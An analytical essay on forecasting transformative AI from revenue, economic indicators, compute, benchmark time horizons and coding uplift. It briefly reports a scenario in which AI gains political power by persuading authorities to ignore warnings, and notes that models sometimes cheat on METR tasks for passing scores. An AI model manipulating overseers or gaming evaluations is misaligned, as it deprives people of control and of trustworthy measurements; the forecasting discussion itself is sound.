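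How far to shift depends on what else could have caused the growth. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) argues that people who want to be cautious should give revenue and benchmark trends more weight than a survey of experts. It says that the trends could break for technical or political reasons, but that expecting a break isn't the conservative position. Yarrow Bouchard replied that revenue growth so far is also compatible with an investment bubble, or with useful narrow AI products that won't lead to AGI soon.

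A bubble is a better explanation for Nvidia's sales than for the developers' revenue, because Nvidia's sales depend on expected demand, though some of the developers' customers may be spending investors' money. The narrow AI explanation is harder to dismiss, because much of Anthropic's success has come from coding and productivity tools. Revenue from a few kinds of work can multiply for years, then stop growing once AI has taken over most of the work customers will pay for. Until then, a narrow AI could bring in the same revenue as one on its way to doing every job.

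### The chance that growth holds

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated about a 35% chance that AI revenue would grow at least exponentially until AI accounted for 20% of US GDP, with more than $600 billion in revenue, before 2030. He estimated about a 30% chance that revenue would grow that fast up to $2 trillion worldwide. Erdil's 30% chance of full remote work automation within ten years also depended on revenue growth not slowing, so the two had similar confidence in their trends. However, Greenblatt's trend would take a little over four years, and Erdil's nearly twice as long.

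A rule of thumb gives a similar answer. The AI Futures Project suggests, in discussing benchmark trends, that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one version of this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. AI revenue had been tripling annually for about 2.5 years when Greenblatt wrote, and would have to keep tripling for another 4.2 years to reach $2 trillion, so the chance of reaching it on trend was 2.5/6.7, or 37%. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years by the end of 2025 and would need three more years of such growth to reach $10 trillion, which gives a 50% chance. The 50% figure is surely too high, because the rule doesn't account for how much computing power Anthropic can buy or how large the world economy is.

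Greenblatt's $600 billion now looks easier to reach than when he made his estimate. Reaching the worldwide equivalent, $1.2 trillion, by the end of 2029 required growth of about 2.5x a year from $20 billion in mid-2025, but requires only 2x a year from $131 billion in October 2026. With growth slowing along Erdil's middle curve, revenue passes $1.2 trillion in early 2029 if growth starts at 4.5x a year, and in mid-2030 if it starts at 2.6x. Someone who agreed with Greenblatt's 35% in 2025 has reason to raise that estimate now, although OpenAI's two flat months are a reason not to raise it much.

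A chance of about a third makes transformative AI before 2030 a serious possibility, but not the median forecast. Greenblatt, who doesn't think revenue extrapolation is a great forecasting method, drew the same conclusion. If growth slows, the date depends on when and how sharply it slows, and he thought revenue trends were compatible with a median almost any distance into the future.

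## Growth, interest rates and other economic signals

If AI transforms the economy, the effects should eventually appear in growth, wages and financial markets as well as in AI companies' revenue. Economists have used several of these measures to judge how close transformative AI is, and most of these measures suggest later dates than revenue does.

### GDP and productivity

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested whether the US economy was nearing a singularity, which he defined as growth passing 20% a year. Cheap computing doesn't guarantee such growth, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. If information can easily replace those inputs, businesses will use more and more of it, and growth will accelerate. If it can't, the scarce inputs will limit growth, and further improvements in computing will eventually make no difference.

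Nordhaus worked out seven changes that should appear in the data if information is replacing other inputs.

| Expected change | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts to industries with fast-growing productivity | No |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No. It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend |
| Capital's share of national income rises | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
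| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at a faster rate | No. The rate slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | No. It grew slightly slower |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, but slowly. Software went from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 |
| Wage growth accelerates | No. It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% |

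In his model, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of national income. If capital's share keeps following its trend since 2000, that would happen in about 2100, plus or minus 20 years. Extending the trend in information technology's share of capital instead puts it more than a century away.

Nordhaus's data end eight years before ChatGPT's release, but productivity growth has not changed much since. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, put recent US productivity growth only slightly above its 2004 to 2019 trend and attributed the excitement about it mostly to expectations.

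AI has already affected GDP in another way, through investment. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) reports that AI-related investment accounts for a large share of US growth. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside ever does useful work, so this part of growth, like Nvidia's sales, depends on what investors expect.

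Economists don't expect growth to accelerate much soon. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey in which economists expected AI to become far more capable, but their median forecast was 2.5% annual growth through 2030. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took a long time to change the economy.

### Whether growth would rise before the decisive events

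Slow economic growth is reassuring only if growth would rise before AI did anything irreversible. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that growth might not rise in time. He wants to forecast the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different capabilities and take different amounts of time to appear once AI has them.

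AI can speed up the whole economy only if it is cheaper than the workers it replaces and companies design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Gaining political power might take much less. Kokotajlo gives the example of an AI that costs $1 million a day to run, which would be far too expensive to automate ordinary jobs but could still guide a political faction. An AI might only need to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring people who warn about it. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, which would limit its effect on GDP.

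Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent for a point of no return that comes before growth rises. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't take off until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth rises.

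Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects economic growth to rise before anyone builds very powerful AI, because he thinks weaker systems will already have radically transformed the world by then. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year, which means growth would average about 19% a year before it reached 100%. Kokotajlo later reported discussing his own argument with Christiano, who still disagreed. He thought companies would develop products with AI much faster than they had with earlier technologies, so they could deploy each generation widely before a substantially better one arrived.

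A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. The table shows an example with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth | Human share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | | 99% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% | 96% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% | 90% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% | 75% |
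| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% | 25% |

Output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and any growth in human output would push it past double, so Christiano's prediction holds. But GDP still gives little warning, because AI adds only two percentage points to growth in year 2, as an ordinary boom could, and four years later the economy doubles in a single year. Even if Christiano is right, normal growth today is only weak evidence against transformative AI within five years.

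### Interest rates

Financial markets could give an earlier warning, because investors act on what they expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that the best signal is the long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate.

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later than it does now. Some will want to borrow against their future income. With less saving and more borrowing, interest rates rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so either expectation should raise rates.

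A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, and it increases with the risk of extinction. σ measures how willing they are to shift consumption between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

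When Chow and colleagues first made this argument in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly underestimating it.

The 31% rate applies if everyone is certain of the growth. The table below uses the same formula, but for a case in which transformative AI either arrives in five years, raising growth from 1% to 30%, or doesn't arrive before the bond matures.

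| Chance of transformative AI in five years | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 35% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 16.5% | 26.2% |

As investors come to see transformative AI as more likely, interest rates rise slowly at first because a bond's fixed payment is worth most to people in futures where they are still relatively poor. Those futures largely determine the bond's price until transformative AI is very likely. A low 30-year rate therefore shows that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but they could still give it a 10% chance. The 10-year rate is more useful for testing short timelines. If investors gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving within five years, the 10-year rate would be about three percentage points higher, which would be easy to detect.

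Chow and colleagues also tested whether real interest rates rise with expected growth. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated real rates by subtracting expected inflation, based on past inflation, from nominal rates. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, along with professional forecasts covering 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, high real rates also tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. However, these periods overlap, so they provide fewer independent observations than they appear to, and none of them includes growth near 30%.

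The formula can fail for several reasons. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. If people care about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth that made everyone richer together wouldn't reduce their desire to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth takes more than one form. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that new goods could keep extra money valuable however rich people became. For example, if AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. None of these objections applies to the risk of extinction, which should still raise rates.

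*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds a reason to save that the formula leaves out. In its model, each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, so households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates in the model still rise to 10–16% before transformative AI arrives.

### How bonds react to new models

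*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields (the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices) moved around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

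Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, although on the simplest reading of Chow and colleagues' theory they should have risen.

Other news moves bond yields too, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with thousands of sets of random dates. Changes this large within 15 trading days either side of a release would appear by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. For 30 days either side, the figure was 13%. The effect is probably real, but the evidence isn't firm because there were only 30 releases and their windows overlap.

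It's also unclear what the fall means. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. That reduction in the chance of an extreme outcome adds up to about three percentage points over 30 years. It would be odd for investors to think transformative AI less likely after releases that made forecasters expect it sooner.

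Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, including that the gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy safe bonds, pushing yields down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that AI makes US government debt safer, because faster growth would improve the government's finances. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which is hard to explain by the pace of AI progress alone.

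In *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, the investment company PIMCO likewise found no consistent evidence that rates rise on AI news. Forecasters don't know which of these effects is larger, so they can't use a change in rates to work out how the expected date of transformative AI has changed. The absence of very high rates still suggests that investors don't confidently expect growth of 30% a year soon.

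Companies' investment plans suggest more optimism. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), cited by Andrews and Farboodi, argues that large technology companies' spending on AI implies high expected GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. But the managers making these plans are a much smaller and more enthusiastic group than the world's bondholders.

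### Share prices

Chow and colleagues consider AI share prices harder to interpret than bonds, though shares might seem a more direct measure. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of it should lower their prices, while hopes of rapid growth may raise them. Growth itself has opposing effects, because it increases future profits but also raises interest rates, which makes each future dollar worth less today. With σ equal to 1, these effects cancel exactly for a company whose profits grow in line with the economy. With a lower σ, faster growth reduces the company's share price.

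An AI company's profits could grow much faster than the economy, but a high share price could have several explanations. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, investors valued the company at more than $2 trillion, about 25 times its October revenue run rate. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and expect the company to be worth six times its annual revenue in 2031. It would then need revenue of about $540 billion, which requires growth of less than 1.5x a year. Investors who saw a 25% chance of $2 trillion in revenue and a 75% chance of only $50 billion would pay about the same price. The price could therefore reflect an expectation that Anthropic will be an extremely successful software company, or a one-in-four chance that it will reach Greenblatt's threshold for full remote work automation.

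### Labour share and adoption

If AI did all the work, wages would make up very little of national income. Erdil notes that extending the trend in labour's share of the US economy gives timelines of a century or longer. If labour's share fell from 60% by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate at which Nordhaus found capital's share to be rising, it would take 85 years to reach 20% and 128 years to reach zero.

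But this trend mostly reflects changes that happened before AI could replace many workers. Nordhaus didn't know why capital's share was rising, and noted that housing and measurement errors might explain much of it. The decline could also accelerate sharply. In the earlier table, where AI output triples every year, the human share falls by just over two points in year 2. At that rate, the share would take another 30 years to reach 25%, but in the table it takes four.

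Business adoption has a similar problem. If a fifth of businesses used AI and the share rose by two percentage points a year, full adoption would take 40 years. At six points a year, it would take about 13. Neither date helps much in forecasting transformative AI, because adoption surveys count a business that uses a chatbot to draft emails the same as one that has automated most of its work. Every business could adopt AI without changing much, or a few large companies could automate most of their work while small ones ignored it.

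### Why revenue is an earlier signal

AI revenue avoids some of these problems because it also rises when existing customers use AI more. Most of Anthropic's revenue growth has come from this increased use, which an adoption survey would miss.

Revenue also shows rapid growth while AI is still a tiny part of the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate more than quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026, an increase of $101 billion. Even if all of that had counted as extra US output, it would have been only about 0.3% of GDP, too little to distinguish from an ordinary good year. GDP figures also come out every quarter, but they can't show how fast AI use is growing until AI is a much larger part of the economy.

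Bond and share prices can move even earlier and change daily, but they reflect everything that affects saving and risk, not only investors' beliefs about AI. Revenue measures what customers have already paid for. Erdil prefers Nvidia's revenue partly because the company publishes it every quarter, so a forecaster who expects it to keep doubling each year can check within a few months whether it is growing more slowly than that.

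## Forecasting from computing power and benchmark scores

Before AI companies had much revenue to extrapolate from, forecasters used trends in computing power. They estimated how much computation the human brain performs, then projected when a computer that could match it would become affordable.

### Computing power and the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved his date to 2040. Around the same time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted the late 2020s.

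A computer as powerful as a brain is of little use without the right program, and developers now create AI programs by training them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as the brain. Because better algorithms get the same result from less computation, she combined computation and algorithmic progress into one measure, effective compute. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

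Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE keep this approach and add a feedback loop. They divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and AI can take over the remaining tasks sooner.

Davidson's model originally gave a date of 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. GATE gives 2034. The estimate of how much computation AI needs is still untested.

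Even a thousandfold error in that estimate would shift the forecast date by only 4.6 years if the computation used to train the largest models grew 4.5x a year, and by less if algorithms also improved. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that this computation had grown 4–5x a year since 2010. But growth this fast can't continue indefinitely. In 2025 a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips, and that stock was growing 2.3x a year. If both trends continued and training runs didn't get longer, a single run would need every chip by about 2031.

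Epoch AI expected the trend to last until 2030, but declined to use it to predict when AI could match a skilled human at any cognitive task. Nobody knows how much more computing power that would take, or whether it would also require new algorithms. Many forecasters now instead extrapolate from what AI can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most benchmarks give a percentage, which stops being informative once models approach 100%. METR's time horizon uses human working time, which has no maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

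1. METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks.
3. It gives an AI model the same tasks, with six attempts at each.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
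5. It reads off the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is a ninety-ninth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

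A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

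The human times also come from people who were new to the task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knew the project would often finish much sooner.

### How fast horizons have grown

METR forecasts from these measurements by plotting the horizons of leading models against their release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The readings below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

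| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. The difference is large over a year, because doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3, and doubling every four months by 8.

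METR extended its set of tasks in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster in 2024, around the time developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Developers train these models partly by rewarding correct answers (reinforcement learning), which works best when a computer can check the answer. METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check, so AI progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

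In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought growth would probably fall back towards its long-run rate, because developers had been expanding reinforcement learning very quickly and couldn't keep doing so once it used most of their training computation. The November figures show no sign of that slowdown yet.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids relying on one set of tasks. Epoch AI gives each model a capability score, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The predicted result is

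benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results it has collected. Models don't all need to have taken the same tests, because the benchmarks they share connect them to one another. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

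If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 15 points better scores 82%, and one 30 points better scores 95%. Progress on the benchmark seems to slow even though capability rises by the same amount each time, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gain 14 to 15 points a year on the index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version. Anthropic also has its own version, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Some of that speedup could be Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

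ECI and time horizons show nearly the same pace of progress. Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the 80% time horizon has doubled with about every five-point rise in ECI. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

It is also not obvious what work an AI with a given ECI score could do, so it is even harder to say which score an Automated Coder would have. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. A forecaster can still extend a straight line without such a scale, but the only reason to expect the line to stay straight is that it has been straight so far.

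### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project extrapolates the 80% time horizon to a length it judges sufficient for an Automated Coder. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model, at four hours on METR's chart. The table starts at four hours in April 2026 and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
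|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.4 | Mid-2029 | Early 2028 |
| 1 year | 9.0 | Mid-2031 | Early 2029 |
| 3 years | 10.6 | Mid-2032 | Late 2029 |
| 100 years | 15.6 | Mid-2035 | Mid-2031 |

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* explains that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for AC from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change brings the date forward by only six months. He also lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which would bring a three-year horizon forward by about 16 months. Together with other changes, these revisions moved his median forecast for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

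The horizon required for AC is nevertheless mostly guesswork. Kokotajlo had earlier wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. AC would arrive more than three years later under the second requirement than under the first if horizons grew at the recent pace, and six years later if they grew at the older one.

The gap narrows if growth is superexponential. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the horizon reaches one month after 17 months, 100 years after 32 months, and infinity after 40 months. The AI Futures Project prefers this kind of curve because it expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which would require an infinite horizon.

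METR's data don't yet support that curve. METR found that constant exponential growth fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity in a finite time. In Kokotajlo's version of the December 2025 model, switching to exponential growth delayed AC by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with the recent doubling time of about four months brought it forward again to 2030. The shape and speed of the curve therefore mattered more than whether he required one year or three.

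There may be no right time horizon to choose as the threshold for an Automated Coder. A company could split a year-long software project into pieces that each take a week or two, so a horizon of a few weeks might be enough. But engineers also decide what to build, work with colleagues and learn how a particular company's systems behave. If AI improved only at self-contained tasks with clear instructions, even an infinite horizon on those tasks wouldn't make it an Automated Coder.

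### Where the measurements break down

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers 15 months of progress. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

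The choice of statistical method matters less. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. At the recent pace of horizon growth, the correction moves a forecast by little more than a month. METR says statistical choices matter more as models approach the limit of what its tasks can measure.

Models also sometimes cheat, getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR searches for suspicious attempts and has people decide whether to rescore them. If a model passes half of its 16-hour tasks, but a fifth of those passes involve cheating, counting them as failures lowers its success rate to 40%. With β equal to 1, its horizon falls from 16 hours to about 11.

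Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human completion times come from a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people were unusually fast or slow by the same factor on every task, the horizons would all be wrong by that factor and the doubling time wouldn't change. A bigger problem for forecasting, as Kokotajlo points out, is that METR seems to have used more skilled people for the longer tasks. They would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the shorter ones would have, which would make recent models' horizons look too short.

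Horizons also differ by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. METR found that horizons followed similar exponential trends but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon at one kind of work is a thousandth of its horizon at coding, and both double every four months, that work lags coding by more than three years. Full automation of remote work could therefore come well after AC, even if nothing slowed progress.

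### Benchmarks and real work

AI companies have begun to publish how their models perform on employees' real tasks. Naam used these figures to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating METR's results with ECI gives horizons of about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

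Part of that gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four, which is less than nine months of progress at the recent pace. If the full gap stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by less than two years. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon in real work rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

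The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The table shows the results of fitting METR's curve to those figures, using approximate task lengths of three and six hours. The calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each date and extends the curve to much shorter tasks.

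| OpenAI's real research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. Forecasters could find rapid or slow progress in the same data, depending on the success rate they chose. An engineer can use an agent that succeeds half the time by checking its work, but an Automated Coder has to replace the engineer too, so the slower 80% trend is a reason to doubt a short forecast.

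The mix of tasks makes both trends harder to interpret. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. OpenAI warns that employees may also have delegated different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate progress.

METR has tried to make its tests more like real research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget and the person above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, using a version that volunteers had already made much faster. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 sped up training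 by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it.

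These tests matter most for forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs to choose good research directions as well as write code. METR has only a few tasks that require this judgement, too few to fit a trend. It has also had to estimate how long humans take on most tasks in its new set, including the longest ones, on which forecasts of AC increasingly depend.

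## Forecasting from how much AI speeds up AI research

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has preferred to forecast the Automated Coder (AC) from coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives software engineers. The uplift at AC is easier to estimate than the time horizon or revenue at AC, because an AC is already defined by comparing the coding AI can do with what people can do.

### The uplift method

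The simplest version, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. Subtracting 1 leaves only what AI adds. At 1x AI makes no difference, and at 1.5x engineers get half as much coding done again. The wait is

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, an uplift of 20x when AC arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1x. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

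The choice of threshold matters much less here than with time horizons. In the median case, the full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32x at AC. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose a lower figure because the full model leaves out coding tasks that AI can do but less efficiently than people. Using 32x would delay the forecast date by only three and a half months, and using 10x would bring it forward by about five.

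The present uplift and the doubling time matter more. The table keeps the threshold at 20x and counts from mid-August 2026.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | March 2029 | April 2030 | October 2031 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AC approaches, because AI takes over the last coding tasks that still need people and also speeds up AI research. The forecasters expect this to matter less for uplift than the equivalent change does for time horizons.

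They were still very uncertain. Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

### Evidence on uplift

Kokotajlo's figure of 2x is a compromise between sources that disagree widely. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the geometric mean of the responses was 4x. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour that goes into AI research, and his figure for coding alone would presumably have been higher. METR's study of software developers found 1.04x to 1.2x, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

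METR thinks its study underestimated the speedup, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Greenblatt's estimate is one person's judgement of companies he doesn't work for.

The staff surveys probably err in the other direction. In an earlier METR study, developers tended to overestimate how much AI was helping them, even though it slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

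Counting code avoids asking people for their opinion, but it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said that for this reason the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Estimates of the doubling time also depend on the surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later figure came from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-run trend in capability. The AI Futures Project therefore calculated the doubling time as if Mythos Preview had come out when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthened it to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months, partly out of deference to Lifland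 and Greenblatt.

Exaggeration by staff distorts the doubling time only if the degree of exaggeration changes. If staff always report three times the true gain, the true and reported gains grow equally fast. But suppose they reported the first gain accurately, at 0.25, and the second as 3 when it was really 1. The true gain would then have doubled twice instead of 3.6 times, and the adjusted doubling time would be more than six months.

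### From faster coding to faster progress

Coding uplift is only one influence on the pace of AI progress. Besides coding, researchers choose experiments, interpret results and hold meetings. Experiments need computing power as well as labour, and some progress comes from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI has raised the overall pace of progress, taking all of these into account.

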